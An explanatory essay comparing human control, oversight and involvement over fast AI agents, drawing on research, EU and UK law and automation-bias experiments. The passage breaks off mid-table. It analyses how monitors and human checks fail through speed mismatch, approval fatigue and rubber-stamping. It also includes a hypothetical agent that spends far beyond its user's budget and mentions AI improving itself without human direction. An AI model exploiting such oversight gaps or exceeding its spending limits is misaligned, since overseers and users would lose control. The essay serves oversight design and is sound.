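# Human control, human oversight and human involvement: which one makes fast AI agents safer

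## What control, oversight and involvement mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can delete records, spend money or publish private data before anyone has reviewed them. Lawmakers and vendors usually respond by promising that a person will be somewhere in the process, which they call "human control", "human oversight" or "a human in the loop". They often use these terms interchangeably. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, asks organisations to maintain "meaningful human control and oversight" over agents but does not distinguish between control and oversight.

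Human control is the power to stop or change an action before it takes effect, either live or through limits built in beforehand. Human oversight means monitoring and reviewing what a system does, during or after the event. Human involvement is the loosest term and means human judgment at some stage of a process, whether or not it can stop a given action. A company can involve people heavily without giving them any control, or have strong control over a system that nobody monitors.

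The confusion over these terms is partly historical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three separate fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, it is someone whose feedback is used to train the model. The phrase therefore includes people who label training examples, even though they have no say over what the finished system does.

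### One agent, five human roles

Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy its shared drive by merging duplicates, moving stray files and deleting what nobody needs. An approver says yes or no to each deletion before it happens. A watcher follows the agent on a screen and has a stop button. A rule-setter has configured the file server to block any deletion outside one folder of old drafts. A log reader reviews the record the next day. A task-setter chose the job and the tools the agent may use.

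| Role | Control | Oversight | Involvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approver | Yes, through an approval gate | Only of the requests that she reads | Yes, at each deletion |
| Watcher | Yes, if the button works in time | Yes, live | Yes, throughout |
| Rule-setter | Yes, through a limit set in advance | No | Yes, when writing the rule |
| Log reader | No, for yesterday's deletions | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards |
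| Task-setter | Only by withholding tools | No | Yes, at the start |

The approver and the watcher both have control, but they start from opposite defaults. The agent deletes nothing unless the approver says yes, while under the watcher it deletes by default and he can only stop it. The log reader may be able to restore a file from backup or change the agent's instructions for the next day, but he could not have stopped the deletion he is reading about. Choosing the job gives the task-setter no power over any particular deletion, but she does have control if she gives the agent a credential that cannot delete anything, because she has set a limit in advance.

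One person can hold all five roles, and in a small firm one person probably does. Mitchell and colleagues describe the ordinary user of an agent this way. The user pursues their own goal but must also grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy, judge the safety of its steps and foresee their possible consequences. But Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that a person who has to act for a process to run is part of that process, and may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. Where nobody else can take over the front-line role, they suggest having an independent reviewer at a higher level look at patterns across many decisions.

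Some scales rank agents by what they leave the user to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises them, the user is an operator who directs every action, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences, an approver who gives permission in specified risky situations, or an observer who can only monitor. The scale is useful for describing products but less useful for sorting safeguards, because the rule about the drafts folder could accompany any of the five levels.

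### Sorting by timing and sorting by cause

Two recent papers define these terms, starting from different questions. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) ask when a safeguard acts and at what level of the organisation. In their account, control is operational and takes place before or during operation, while oversight is either a governance function, such as an audit, or happens after the fact. They draw on management literature, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching over other people's activities without carrying them out. Control therefore aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects them, corrects them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only when it is paired with a control. For example, an alarm for unusual deletions protects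 files only if someone can then halt the agent.

Manheim and Homewood also write of "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and steps in. This fits the scheme poorly because it is neither governance nor after the fact, so they treat the monitoring as a trigger for a control. They also accept that the label can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, a human quality inspector at the end of a production line oversees the line if the two are separate systems, but is a human in the loop if they are one system.

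*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms, which describe where a person stands relative to the loop. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux think these spatial terms hide what matters, which is what happens when the person does nothing, so they redefine the two main terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it.

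An older ten-level scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000, crosses this line between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. If the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, a causal difference that looks on the scale like one more step in machine authority.

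Baum and Laux then divide correction by its timing. In synchronous, or live, correction, someone watches the system and can intervene at once. In asynchronous, or delayed, correction, someone reviews logs every day or every week and changes how the system will behave from then on. In anticipatory correction, someone sets the boundaries for the system before it acts. Live correction can involve a wait. If the company held deletions in a queue until evening so that a reviewer could pull files out, Baum and Laux would still class the review as live, with latency, because the reviewer can act before the files are deleted. Other researchers have begun to use the scheme. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classes its own setting as asynchronous because people review the system periodically.

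Applied to the tidying agent, the two schemes come out like this:

| Role | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approver | Human control | In the loop: a gate |
| Watcher | Active oversight that triggers control | On the loop, synchronous |
| Rule-setter | Technical control | On the loop, anticipatory, if someone can revise the rule |
| Log reader | Oversight after the fact | On the loop, asynchronous |
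| Task-setter | Technical control where she withholds tools | In the loop for the job as a whole, outside it for each deletion |

The papers disagree most about the word "oversight". Baum and Laux use it only for people on the loop who are prepared for the role and in a position to monitor and intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially. Someone who routinely approves every request is in the loop but doesn't meet this definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, defines oversight as monitoring plus intervening and divides it into three layers. The real-time layer can halt or override a single output before harm occurs. Above it are a systemic layer, where developers might notice a model drifting and retrain it, and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. The stop button is part of oversight under this definition,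 but Manheim and Homewood count it as control.

Watching a system is oversight, and being able to stop it is control. The choice of words matters little as long as the two are kept distinct. A person who watches a system and has a working stop button has both. If the button is disconnected, that person has only oversight, however closely they watch. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed forms of human involvement. They include approving outputs, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, using a stop button, and examining an output after someone contests it. She added that oversight under the European Union's AI Act covers only some of these forms.

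*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to classify these arrangements, based on how much the human's answers can alter the result. It borrows from the theory of computation the idea of a program that can pause and put questions to an outside source, and treats the human as that source. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the process finish or halt it, as when a driver accepts or rejects a single route from a route planner. In an endpoint action, the person makes one real choice at the end and that choice becomes the output, as when the driver picks one of several routes. In an involved interaction, the program and the person go back and forth many times, as when the driver helps to shape the trip from the beginning.

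Chiodo and colleagues class both the approver and the watcher as trivial monitoring, which merges the two roles that Baum and Laux separate. Chiodo and colleagues are right that neither person can fix a bad plan, only refuse it. But when an agent moves faster than its supervisor, what it does when no one responds probably matters more. If the supervisor steps away, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that acts unless vetoed keeps deleting.

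### When a person writes the rule and a machine applies it

Whether the rule about the drafts folder counts as human control is a harder question. Somebody chose the rule, perhaps months ago, but the file server now applies it thousands of times with nobody looking.

Manheim and Homewood classify programmed constraints, rule-based limits and sandboxes (closed-off environments that confine what a program can reach) as technical control. They reserve "human control" for people in the loop and for shutdown procedures. Baum and Laux, by contrast, argue that someone who sets boundaries in advance is correcting the system, provided that the limit applies to a live process, fits a particular deployment, and can be revised once people have seen how the system behaves. They put most weight on the last condition, and treat a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design.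 Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to intervene. A driver who can adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand still shapes what it does.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They argue that writing on "loss of control" to AI rarely establishes what control is, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Such control can be indirect, through constraints and incentives. By this standard, a company that ends up with a tidy drive and all its records intact is in control, regardless of who or what blocked the bad deletions. The definition suits a paper that also covers governments and whole societies, but it is too wide to distinguish the person who approves actions from the person who sets the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is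 more careful, saying that automated checks and bounded permissions "can support human governance" by keeping consequential activity within limits that people can assess. A working group at the 2025 seminar was stricter still. According to the report by Langer and colleagues, it held that design and training make oversight possible but are not themselves oversight.

Whether a rule can replace a person seems to depend on what human control is for. A rule that blocks a bad deletion prevents damage as well as a person who blocks it, and does so faster. But if the aim is for somebody to judge the particular case, the rule falls short, because its author judged a whole class of cases at once. For example, a rule may permit deletions from a folder of old drafts because its author never considered that the only signed copy of a contract might end up there. Manheim and Homewood list such specification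 gaps among the ways technical control fails. They hold that preset limits are sufficient on their own only where engineers can formalise every relevant situation, as they can for a fuel injector pump. Engineers cannot do this for a company's shared drive.

An enforced limit can therefore reasonably count as control, because it stops actions before they take effect, although the human judgment in it was general and came earlier. Human judgment is further removed when a second AI model reviews each deletion and can block it. A person chose this checker, but nobody decided how it should judge the contract. The person who sets a rule can state in advance how it will treat any file on the drive, but nobody can predict a model's decisions with certainty. The checker is still a form of control if it can block a deletion. How far that control is human depends on whether people can inspect the checker's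 decisions and change it, which is Baum and Laux's revision test.

Vendors already let users replace many small decisions with one large one, such as turning on a sandbox. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these prompts: a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, and a setting that turns off every prompt, which the company calls unsafe in most situations. Another Anthropic post describes the sandbox as a set of boundaries within which the agent can work freely.

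*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. That is too strong as a general claim, since Claude Code asks for approval by default, but it is fair for an agent that takes thousands of steps while its user is asleep. Baum and Laux similarly expect that limits set in advance may still work when an agent acts too fast and on too large a scale for people to correct it, either live or after a delay.

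### Enough time to act

Whether a live safeguard can work at all depends first on the clock. A person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act, and all of that must fit inside the time to harm, meaning the time between the start of an action and the point at which its damage can no longer be prevented:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

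Manheim and Homewood describe a speed mismatch, in which supervision fails because harm occurs before a person has time to understand and react.

Suppose the tidying agent starts deleting a folder of 4,000 client records, which has no backup, at 100 files a second. The folder is empty after 40 seconds. The watcher notices after 20 seconds, takes another 30 to work out that these are client records, and needs 5 more to reach the button. By then 55 seconds have passed, and the last file was deleted 15 seconds ago. A quicker watcher would save only the later files, because the time to harm for the first file is close to zero.

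The company can try to make its watcher faster, but it will usually gain more by lengthening the time to harm. If the server keeps deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, the watcher has 30 days to react instead of 40 seconds, and even the log reader can act in time. Similarly, banks can sometimes reverse a payment after discovering that it was fraudulent, an example that Manheim and Homewood use. An approval gate also satisfies the condition, because the action doesn't start until the approver decides. She can take as long as she likes, though this delays the action. With a limit set in advance, no person has to react, so only the machine's reaction time matters.

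The fatal crash of an Uber test car in March 2018 shows how an arrangement can look like live control but leave a person too little time to act. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct it from the official accident report. The car drove itself while an employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Its software first detected a pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before, which is about as long as a person takes to react. A safeguard that depended on the warning could not have worked. Watching the road would have given the operator several seconds, but the operator had been looking down since about 6 seconds before the crash. A company that promises a human supervisor ought to say whether that person is supposed to notice danger unaided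 or wait for the machine's warning, because this determines how much time the person has to act.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists usable evidence, authority to intervene, and a means of changing the outcome as things a reviewer needs in addition to enough time.

### Coverage, detection and remediation

The time condition gives a yes or a no. For a rough quantity, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates, in situations where no better measurement exists:

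$$\text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{remediation}$$

Coverage is the share of bad actions that reach a checker. The detection rate is the share of those that the checker recognises as bad. Remediation is the share of the recognised bad actions that somebody stops or corrects.

Suppose the agent wrongly deletes 100 files. The log reader gets through half of the log, which contains 50 of the bad deletions. He recognises 80% of them as mistakes, which is 40. Backups exist for 90% of those, so he restores 36. The overall recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and 64 files stay lost, even though each rate seems reasonable on its own. Because the rates multiply, he recovers nothing if any one of them is zero, such as when he catches every mistake but there are no backups.

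The measure is crude because it treats losing a duplicate and losing a contract as equal. It also depends on how many of the bad actions are covered, and reading half of a log covers half of the mistakes only if they are spread evenly through it. If the agent can delete files with a command that the log does not record, the true coverage is lower than anyone reading the log would guess. The formula is useful because it leads people to ask for three numbers instead of settling for an assurance that someone reviews the log.

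The detection rate is the hardest of the three to know, because it depends on the state of the person checking. Automation bias and approval fatigue can both lower it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine does not flag, instead of checking for oneself. MDDI describes it as over-trust in an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. Because it comes from trust, it can affect even the first request. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar approval requests. Anthropic describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. It comes from repetition, so it can affect even someone who does not trust the machine.

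An approver who clicks yes to 100 requests without reading them still has full coverage, and her record looks the same as that of a colleague who read them all. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to define which significant checkpoints require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

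## What European and British law requires

Singapore's advice is voluntary, but the European Union and the United Kingdom have written human roles into binding law, and the role differs from law to law. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires that people be able to supervise certain systems while they run. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that a machine makes alone. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which the test is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

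Two invented cases help show how these laws differ. Maria applies online for a loan of €10,000, and a scoring model rejects her within seconds because it wrongly counted a year of parental leave as unemployment. Tom asks an AI agent to buy him a laptop for about €500, and the agent buys one for €1,900 while he is at lunch.

### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to implement. The article also lists what the people overseeing the system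 must be able to do.

| Point in Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Oversight |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Oversight |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Oversight |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Control, if the overseer acts before the output takes effect |
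| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Control, if the halt comes in time |

Article 14 therefore combines oversight with a capacity for control, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A lender could satisfy all five points even if nobody looked at Maria's application before the refusal went out.

Point (b) unusually writes a psychological finding into law, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the machine. An overseer can know about this bias and still give in to it, and the article sets no limit on how often an overseer may wrongly agree. Point (e) requires a way to stop the system safely, which can take more than a button. A loan system can stop safely by leaving applications in a queue, but a system that halts halfway through a transfer between two accounts may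 leave the money in neither. The provider therefore has to work out beforehand how the system can stop safely. According to the explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the system should also help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene".

Article 14 contains one true approval gate. When a remote biometric system, such as a camera network that recognises faces, identifies somebody, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the same blurred photograph misleads both reviewers, up to 20% could get through, the same as with one reviewer. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where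 a false match can lead to someone being detained.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but Maria's bank would still have to appoint a competent overseer because that concession doesn't extend to the oversight duty.

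The requirement that overseers have authority matters because they often lack it. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the data protection supervisor of the EU's own institutions, describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

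None of these duties binds Maria's lender yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, from 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

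### Decisions that a machine takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to this article.

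The word "solely" is the weak point. If a clerk at Maria's bank clicks "confirm" under every refusal, the bank can say that a person took the decision. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, EU data protection authorities ruled out such token gestures and asked for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold lenders scores that estimated how likely a person was to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her only general information and argued that the lender took the decision. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, applicants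 would lose protection, because the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score. After *SCHUFA*, a court has to ask how much a person's judgment contributed to the decision, as well as whether a person made it.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission's wider Digital Omnibus package would amend the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that those changes were still under negotiation when the AI amendment passed. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the proposed redesign of Article 22. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that talks cannot start until the European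 Parliament has settled its own.

### What counts as meaningful

Under Britain's 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement and what does not.

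The same Act reduces the consequences of failing the test. The EU rule prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the British rule generally permits them if the company offers safeguards. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The British limits are tighter where sensitive data, such as health records, are involved. So a British lender can admit that no human is meaningfully involved in its decisions and keep making them that way, as long as someone will review the case afterwards.

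Regulators judge human involvement by different tests. In guidance on the earlier British rule, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office focused on timing and effort. It looked at whether a person weighs up and interprets the machine's result before applying it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) focuses on results, though it says that it is not interpreting the law. It calls oversight meaningful when active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective when it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A clerk who reads every file carefully but never improves a decision would not meet the EDPS standard.

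The EDPS also gives an example of how human decision-making can become a formality. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision, but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. When people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS advises the deployer to presume that the system is operating on its own and to supervise it accordingly. This advice is practical because a deployer can check the rate of agreement in its own records. A high rate gives the deployer a reason to test reviewers with recommendations it knows are wrong, though it doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since the system may be right.

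### The loan and the laptop

| Law | Maria's loan refusal | Tom's laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027) | Oversight, with a power to override or reverse | Nothing, because shopping is not a high-risk use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement: a real human decision, or human review if she asks for it | Uncertain; at most involvement after the purchase |
| UK Act of 2025 | Involvement: a meaningful human part in the decision, or review if she asks for it | Uncertain; at most involvement after the purchase |

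The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use. So from December 2027, Maria's lender will need a competent overseer who can reverse the refusal, and it will have to tell her that it uses such a system. Under the GDPR and the British Act, she can ask for a person to review her case, and that person may well notice the parental leave. These steps can happen days later without much loss, because the lender can still grant the loan.

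The laws fit Tom's case badly. A purchase has a legal effect because it creates a contract, but Article 22 was written for organisations that make decisions about people, and Tom's agent was acting for him. If a court applied the article, Tom's explicit consent might bring the purchase under an exception. He could then ask the agent's provider for human intervention, but the seller would already have his €1,900. A spending cap of €500 would have stopped the purchase, but none of the three laws requires one.

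Ordinary consumer law helps Tom. In both the EU and the UK, a buyer can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, which extends the time to harm from a second to two weeks. Tom could cancel a laptop order this way but not a flight, because the cancellation right excludes passenger transport. More consumer rules may come from the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It would add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), but Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

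### Is good oversight better than a formal human step?

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22 does as worded. On their reading, Article 22 is satisfied if a human was present in the decision chain, even a clerk who confirms everything. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which a prepared overseer can provide without handling every case.

A rough calculation shows that an overseer who checks a sample of decisions can correct more errors than a clerk who signs them all. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year. A clerk who must sign every refusal, but barely reads them, recognises 2% of the errors and so helps 20 people. An overseer who reads one refusal in ten, but recognises 60% of the errors she sees, helps 60. She may also notice that many of them had taken parental leave and have the model corrected, which protects next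 year's applicants too. But if the clerk worked as carefully as the overseer, he would help 600. The overseer's advantage in Baum and Laux's comparison comes from her careful attention, and her position outside the decision helps only if it makes that attention easier to sustain.

Baum and Laux also compare Article 14 at its best with Article 22 at its worst. They acknowledge this by referring to a "merely formal" human step and to what Article 22 seems to demand at first sight. Yet the 2018 guidelines, *SCHUFA* and the British wording have all moved the law towards requiring more than a person's mere presence. Article 22 also gives Maria an enforceable right to have a person reconsider her own case, which Article 14 does not. An overseer who samples one refusal in ten will probably never see her case. So Baum and Laux are right about the wording and about rubber-stamping, but their argument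 doesn't justify replacing one article with the other, and a lender in the EU will have to comply with both.

It is also unclear how to establish that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess this requirement, which includes overseers' awareness of their own bias and understanding of the system's limits. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but cannot test a person's vigilance that way. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

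A deeper objection is that Article 14 assumes an overseer who can keep up with the system. It lists only human abilities and specifies no reaction time. This does little harm in lending, but it matters more for AI safety components in critical infrastructure, which also count as high-risk. If such a component wrongly cuts off part of a power grid within milliseconds, the stop button can prevent only the next mistake. The EDPS adds that a system might not hand over to a human in an unusual situation, even when it registers high uncertainty, unless somebody has built in a mechanism for doing so. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise, because people trust accurate systems more and so are less likely to detect their failures.

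Under the article, oversight measures must match the system's level of autonomy, and the provider may build them in, so a regulator could insist on limits that constrain a fast system until a person can react. By Baum and Laux's definition, though, such limits would count as human oversight only if a prepared person could also monitor the system and intervene. It is unclear whether regulators will take the same view, and the standards that might settle the question are mostly unfinished.

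### Green's criticism of oversight policies

The American scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which he wrote while the AI Act was still a draft. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and at correcting it. The second is that requiring this ineffective oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adopting the algorithm.

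Corrêa's later *Better together* defends oversight on other grounds, drawing on research from several disciplines. It claims that oversight can help reduce bias and error, and that assigning it to named people creates accountability. The first claim is compatible with Green's, since oversight that can help may still usually fail. The second raises the problem that worried Green most, because a named person without time or authority is easy to blame. The EDPS agrees with Green on this point and warns against using a human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

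Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm, but thinks lawmakers have focused on the wrong relationship. Banks thinks the quality of oversight depends less on how one person interacts with one machine than on how professionals deal with each other, with developers and with the people affected. AI can weaken these relationships. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, which gives professionals less reason to ask a colleague who might disagree. The proposal suits lending, because three loan officers who had each seen only one odd refusal could discover the parental leave problem by comparing notes. It offers little protection against an agent that completes a purchase in a second.

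The first flaw Green identifies concerns detection, so it affects every safeguard that needs a person to recognise a bad output, including the clerk's signature and the Article 14 overseer. It doesn't affect Tom's missing spending cap in the same way, because a cap works without anyone noticing a problem. Green's demand for evidence in advance still applies, since somebody should test whether the agent can get around the cap.

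### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree to the broadest of these promises, that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced this under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

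The slogan is about control, but most of that list is oversight. Disclosing an incident informs others after it has happened. An independent check is control only if the checker can block a release; otherwise it is a review. Beneficial use is an aim and does not secure human control, oversight or involvement. The compact may also have little legal force in Britain at first, because Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as *Business Quarter* reported in December 2026.

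If the fear is that AI will improve itself without human direction, the matching safeguard is to require human approval before a system trains or deploys its successor. To secure this, the compact would have to name who can refuse approval and require the work to wait if nobody answers.

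## Experiments on people who check machines

Ben Green's first objection to oversight policies is that people are poor at noticing when a machine is wrong. Psychologists began testing this in flight simulators in the 1990s, and researchers have since run similar experiments on radiologists, physicians, officer cadets and thousands of survey respondents. Researchers usually give participants advice that appears to come from a machine, make some of it wrong on purpose, and count how often participants follow the wrong advice. The participants nearly always have the final say, so they have control. The experiments measure how often participants notice the machine's errors, which determines whether that control does any good.

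### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge raised this worry before the experiments, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about the operators of automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Research on vigilance has found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

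Bainbridge called checking a plant computer's decisions an "impossible task" for the operator. The plant has a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot verify those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations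 would not have.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. She thought failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response instead, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her paper draws on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than a new experiment, so it gives reasons to expect a low detection rate but doesn't measure one.

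### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed counts. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, an aid also announced these events and recommended a response.

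The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters warned participants that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Participants could therefore check the aid by looking at another part of the same screen.

The participants made many omission errors and many commission errors. An omission error is failing to respond because the machine raised no alert, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine.

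| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 (implied by the total) |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one participant followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. On average, participants guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors. People can evidently doubt a machine in general and still follow its instructions in a particular case.

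Over all 100 events, the aid raised the score by five, gaining about 11 correct responses where it was right and losing about 6 where it was silent or wrong. The published abstract says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. If each of the 6 lost responses had been twice as serious as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. The same calculation applies to an agent that handles duplicates well but occasionally deletes a contract.

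### Radiologists and physicians

Undergraduates in a simulator have little at stake and little expertise. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious such an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

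| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
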